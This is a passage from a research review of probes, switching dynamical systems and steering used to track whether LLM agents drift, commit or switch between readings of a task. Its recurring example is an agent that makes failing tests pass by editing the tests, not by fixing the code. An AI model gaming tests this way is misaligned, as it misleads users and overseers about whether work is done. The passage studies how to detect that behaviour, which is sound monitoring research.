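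Even an accurate task probe can't show that the task guides the agent's actions. The instruction stays in the context, so the activations can still encode its content after the agent has stopped using it. This may have happened with the ALFWorld agent that correctly restated its task and then put the phone in the wrong place.

ALFWorld is also a limited setting for studying competing interpretations of a task. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), an agent can solve its games with a fixed search order, and the list of available actions alone gives the agent most of the information it needs. One trained agent won 91.8% of new games, and still won 74.6% when the researchers emptied every observation. A probe could therefore detect details of the situation that correlate with a task rather than the goal itself. *HarnessX* (2026), which studied other agents in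 ALFWorld, attributes 89% of failures to inefficient searching or the step limit, and only 4% to confusion between similar objects.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can also predict failure by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, every run gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

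Early in a run, monitors, including probes of the activations, scored between about 0.50 and 0.55 when they compared only runs of the same task by the same agent. The signal grew stronger later in the run. *Goal-Drift Probes* made its predictions close to the failure, so its high AUC could reflect a real change within runs, but confirming this would require comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

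Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on three small models in a crafting game and a shopping simulation. In general, the probes were as good at predicting failure in the first round as a monitor of the agent's behaviour was at its best, two or three rounds later. An agent has little time to drift in one round, so this result fits early commitment or task difficulty better than drift. The researchers scored each run with a probe that had not been trained on that task, but a probe can still detect that an unfamiliar task is hard.

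Comparing runs of one task removes this problem, but agents that have read the same documents have similar activations whether or not they have settled on an interpretation. Mehta and Datta found that the more similar the activations of repeated runs were at the fourth step, the less the full runs varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was absent at the first two steps, and it nearly disappeared, to 0.09, once they controlled for the similarity of the text that the runs had retrieved.

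Two smaller pieces of evidence concern when the change occurs. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that the activations of successful and failed runs began to diverge at the third step. A forum post, *From Drift to Snap*, describes 26 long conversations in which Llama-3.1-70B abruptly began to violate its instructions around the tenth turn. The post has activations only for every fifth turn, so a gradual change over several turns could look abrupt, and a brief return to the earlier state could go unnoticed.

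### The goal, the map and the plan

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the model for what the agent is trying to do, which a failure probe doesn't show. The agent, built on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, saw a complete text map of a small maze and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The researchers trained a probe to use the model's activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

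A probe made from a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe identified only 39.1%, so failing to find information with a linear probe doesn't show that it is missing. The recovered maps were blurred, often with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but even on the largest grids the probe's best guess was on average less than two squares from the actual goal.

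The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of a second probe, which predicted the agent's next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations from before the reasoning were more informative about sequences of five or more moves. Even with these, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

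A researcher could mistake these shifts for switches between interpretations. If they recorded activations before the reasoning at one step and after it at the next, the agent would seem to lose track of its goal and then recover it. To avoid this, every measurement has to come from the same point in the agent's cycle.

The maps also help explain the agent's mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map the probe recovered. An agent can therefore appear to abandon its goal when it has only misjudged its surroundings.

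In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that had no use. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction. "Reach the goal" and "collect the key" could therefore serve as two rival goals in an environment where every detail is known. The map probe had no category for keys, but a probe that did could show whether the activations represent the key more strongly as the agent turns towards it, and whether they then return to representing the goal more strongly.

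Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This worked only when they changed all the layers at once, and only at the map tokens or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. So a probe can recover information from a place in the model where changing that information doesn't affect behaviour.

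### Beliefs that change through a story

Changes and returns are easier to find when the text itself causes them. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed the beliefs of Llama-3.1-8B as it read short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model in a separate query how happy, sad or frightening the story was, on a scale from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

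$$y_t=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i\,P(i\mid \text{story up to sentence } t,\ \text{question})$$

If the model gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, then $y_t$ is 0.74. A linear probe predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without a question. The probe's typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures there and rescues them. Rated happiness fell and then recovered, and the activations followed a similar path away from a positive region and back. Probes can therefore follow a belief that changes and later returns. But events in the story prompted both changes, as the alternating blocks of trials did for the mice, and the path was fairly smooth. Happiness and sadness are also not two interpretations of one story, as repair and pass are of one instruction.

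The same method would work on an agent. After every step, a researcher could copy the context and ask in the copy whether the user would accept an edited test. The question and answer would never enter the run, so they couldn't influence the agent. The answers would provide an imperfect check on a probe.

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model's beliefs. Adding the probe's direction to one layer did little, because later layers corrected for it, but adding it across seven layers worked. The kind of vector they had used in their persona experiments worked in a single layer. A failed attempt to steer therefore doesn't prove that a representation is unimportant. Steering towards sadness also raised ratings for anger. Steering an agent towards the pass reading might likewise make it hurried or careless, and that could be why its behaviour changes.

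### How a switching dynamical system works

A probe detects only what a researcher has trained it to detect. An alternative is to fit a switching dynamical system, which infers hidden states from how activations change over time. It resembles the hidden Markov models used on records of behaviour, except that each state determines how the activations change rather than which action the agent takes.

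The researcher first records the activations at the end of each sentence and compresses them into a shorter vector $z_t$. The simplest model of a sequence of such vectors is one linear rule, which multiplies the current vector by a matrix and adds a constant. A switching model has several such rules, one for each hidden state $s_t$:

$$z_{t+1}=A_{s_t}z_t+b_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad P(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=T_{ij}$$

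Here $A_k$ and $b_k$ define the rule for state $k$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The transition matrix $T$ gives the probability of moving from each state to every other, and its diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying in the same state.

For example, suppose that $z$ is a single number. In state 1, the next value is $0.5z+0.5$, which moves $z$ towards 1. In state 2, it is $0.5z-0.5$, which moves $z$ towards −1. If $z$ is now 0, the next value is 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2. Each state in this example has an attractor, but a fitted state need not have one. Its rule may move the activations through a region without settling there.

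The researcher knows neither the rules nor the states at the start. Expectation-maximisation finds both by alternating between two calculations:

1. Using the current rules, calculate the probability $\gamma_t(k)$ that the system was in state $k$ at each step, given the whole sequence.
2. Using these probabilities as weights, refit the rule for each state, and re-estimate $T$ from the expected number of moves between states.

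In the example, suppose the next value is 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, state 1 now has a probability of about 99%, so this step counts almost entirely towards the rule for state 1. Each round of the two calculations improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and the process stops when the improvement is negligible or after a fixed number of rounds. It can settle on a poor solution, so the starting values matter.

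The researcher must also choose the number of states, usually with a penalty for each additional parameter.

### Hidden states in written reasoning

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) fitted such a model to about 9,800 pieces of written reasoning from eight language models. The activations were compressed to 40 numbers, which kept about half of their variation, and the fitted model used four states. On new data, it explained 68% of the variation in the next sentence's activations, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the states as phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring and putting together an answer.

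The data contain about 40,000 transitions between sentences, or only about four per piece of reasoning, which leaves few chances for a return to an earlier state. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded transitions where the activations moved only slightly. This reduces noise but also removes some of the evidence that would distinguish gradual change from jumps.

Their second experiment is closer to a case of two competing interpretations. They inserted misinformation into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B and measured how strongly each model affirmed the false claim after each of about 50 sentences. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. In some runs, the language model resisted the claim for a while and then abruptly accepted it. A model with three states, for rejection, uncertainty and acceptance, was right 88% of the time in predicting whether Llama-2-70B would finally accept the claim.

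Here the two positions were definite and stable, and the change between them could be abrupt. But the researchers caused the change by adding misinformation, and once a run had entered the acceptance state, the fitted model had a strong pull towards acceptance. These results fit a lasting change in one direction. The two positions were also about whether a claim was true, not about what the user wanted.

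*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason at length, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of general multiple-choice questions. The table gives the effective number of states, which accounts for how evenly a model uses them, and the persistence, which is the share of sentences after which the state stays the same. A model that was in one state 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time would have an effective number of 1.4.

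| Model pair | Effective states, ordinary / reasoning | Persistence, ordinary / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 / 4.65 | 0.70 / 0.82 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 / 5.30 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 / 5.80 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 / 5.59 | 0.74 / 0.79 |

For Llama-8B, a persistence of 0.70 corresponds to stretches in one state of about 3.3 sentences, and 0.82 to about 5.6. The two Qwen pairs in the middle of the table hardly differ in persistence, but their reasoning versions use about twice as many states, which makes their persistence figures hard to compare. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed the number of states at five and kept only problems that both versions solved, the average stretch for Qwen-14B rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences.

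They also proved that the estimated persistence of a state can depend on how many states the analyst allows, even when the data are the same. Suppose a system stays in one state with probability 0.9 at each step. An analyst who allows too many states could split that state into two identical copies and choose between them at random at each step. The model would fit equally well, but the probability of staying in the same copy would be only 0.45, and the average stretch would fall from 10 steps to 1.8. A stable reading could therefore look short-lived.

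### What the controls and interventions establish

To test whether sentence order mattered, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each piece of reasoning and fitted the model again. The switching model predicted the activations slightly better than one linear rule when the sentences were in their real order, but did worse when they were shuffled. Shuffling also shortened the average stretch for the reasoning version of Llama-8B from 7.8 to 3.1 sentences on one set of problems.

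Shuffling the sentences made the stretches shorter but didn't eliminate them. For the ordinary version of Llama-8B, they averaged 6.5 sentences before shuffling and 4.6 after. This may be because sentences about the same problem have similar activations, so they tend to receive the same state in any order. Long stretches alone are therefore weak evidence that a model stays in a state over time.

Shuffling also destroys smooth change, so the test can't distinguish it from switching. Suppose that the probability $x$ of the pass reading rises steadily along a curve:

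$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.2\,x_t(1-x_t)$$

The value $x$ rises from 1% to 99% in about 46 steps, without ever jumping. When $x$ is near 0, the next value is close to $1.2x$, and when $x$ is near 1, it is close to $0.8x+0.2$. A model with two linear rules would therefore fit both ends well and assign one long stretch to each state. It would fit better than a single linear rule, even though the agent drifted gradually throughout.

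A smooth nonlinear model would be a fairer comparison. Carson and Reisizadeh included one, a small neural network called a GRU, in their misinformation experiment. For Llama-2-70B, the GRU explained at most 58% of the variation in the next activations, while the switching model explained 72%. This is better evidence for distinct states than outperforming a linear rule, though the result also depends on how well the researchers trained the GRU.

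Harrasse and colleagues also tested the states by intervention. In one test, they kept the fitted rules but randomly reassigned them among the states, and the predictions became much worse. This confirms that the rules differ from one another, but because the test changed only the statistical model, it doesn't show what the states do in the language model.

In the other test, they changed an ordinary model's activations every 20 tokens, pushing it towards the state that its reasoning version would most likely enter next. They used problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight earlier attempts. With the pushes, Qwen-1.5B solved 60% of such problems on one benchmark within eight new attempts, and Llama-8B solved 46%. Results on the other benchmarks ranged from 22% to 33%.

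Harrasse and colleagues compared these figures with zero, the success rate in the attempts used to select the problems. Some improvement would occur by chance. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. New attempts without pushes, and others with random pushes of the same size, would show how much of the improvement came from the recovered states.

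The main obstacle to treating the states as readings is what the states mean. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence by its role, such as setting up the problem, calculating, checking or giving the answer. In Qwen-1.5B, a single state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. A coding agent would calculate, check and report under both the repair reading and the pass reading, so it could move through all of these states while keeping one reading, or switch readings within a single state. Harrasse and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their results extend to agents, tool use or long-term planning.

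### Following two readings at once

A direct test would need one probe for the repair reading and another for the pass reading. A single scale from repair to pass would be simpler, but a value in the middle could mean that both readings are active or that neither is. With separate probes, the explanations predict different records:

| Repair probe | Pass probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High, low, then high again | Low, high, then low again | Switching |
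| High throughout in some runs | High throughout in the others | Early commitment |
| Falls slowly | Rises slowly | Drift towards the pass reading |
| Falls | Stays low | Loss of the task |
| Moderate throughout | Moderate throughout | Two readings in parallel |

To train the probes, a researcher could give agents unambiguous versions of the instruction, such as "correct the program and leave the tests alone" and "make the tests report success by any means". Examples from the different versions would have to match in the stage of the work, the latest output and, as far as possible, the next action. Otherwise the probes might learn to detect a test file or an error message. The researcher would then apply the probes to runs with the ambiguous instruction, "make the failing tests pass".

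Small changes in the text can disrupt a probe. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a probe that detects when web agents try to use page elements that don't exist. Steering with it removed up to 85% of these errors, but both the probe and the steering worked much less well when the researchers changed the format of the action list. *Latent Undertow* reports that an ordinary typo rotates the direction that a probe reads by 43° to 56° at the affected token, though the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. An agent's context often changes between prose, code and error messages, so a probe might wrongly indicate a switch in interpretation whenever a new kind of text appears. Reading the probe at several token positions in each step would help when the disturbance affects only a few tokens.

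Ordinary probe errors would also create false switches. A probe that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently would show about 36 changes in a 200-step run, even if the agent's reading of the task never changed. The researcher would need to fit a hidden Markov model to the probe scores, compare it with a model of smooth change, and test both on new runs. The inferred switches should also predict later actions that fit only one reading.

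Steering could then test whether the representations affect the agent's choices. From a saved point in a run, the researcher would push the activations towards the pass reading for a few steps and then stop, using random pushes of the same strength as a control. If the agent takes more pass actions during the push, the representation probably influences its behaviour. If it continues to do so for many steps afterwards, the pass reading might be an attractor, or the agent might be following the new actions in its context. Repeating the test with the agent's earlier actions restored when the push ends could separate these explanations. A similar push back towards repair would show whether the agent can hold either reading in the same situation.
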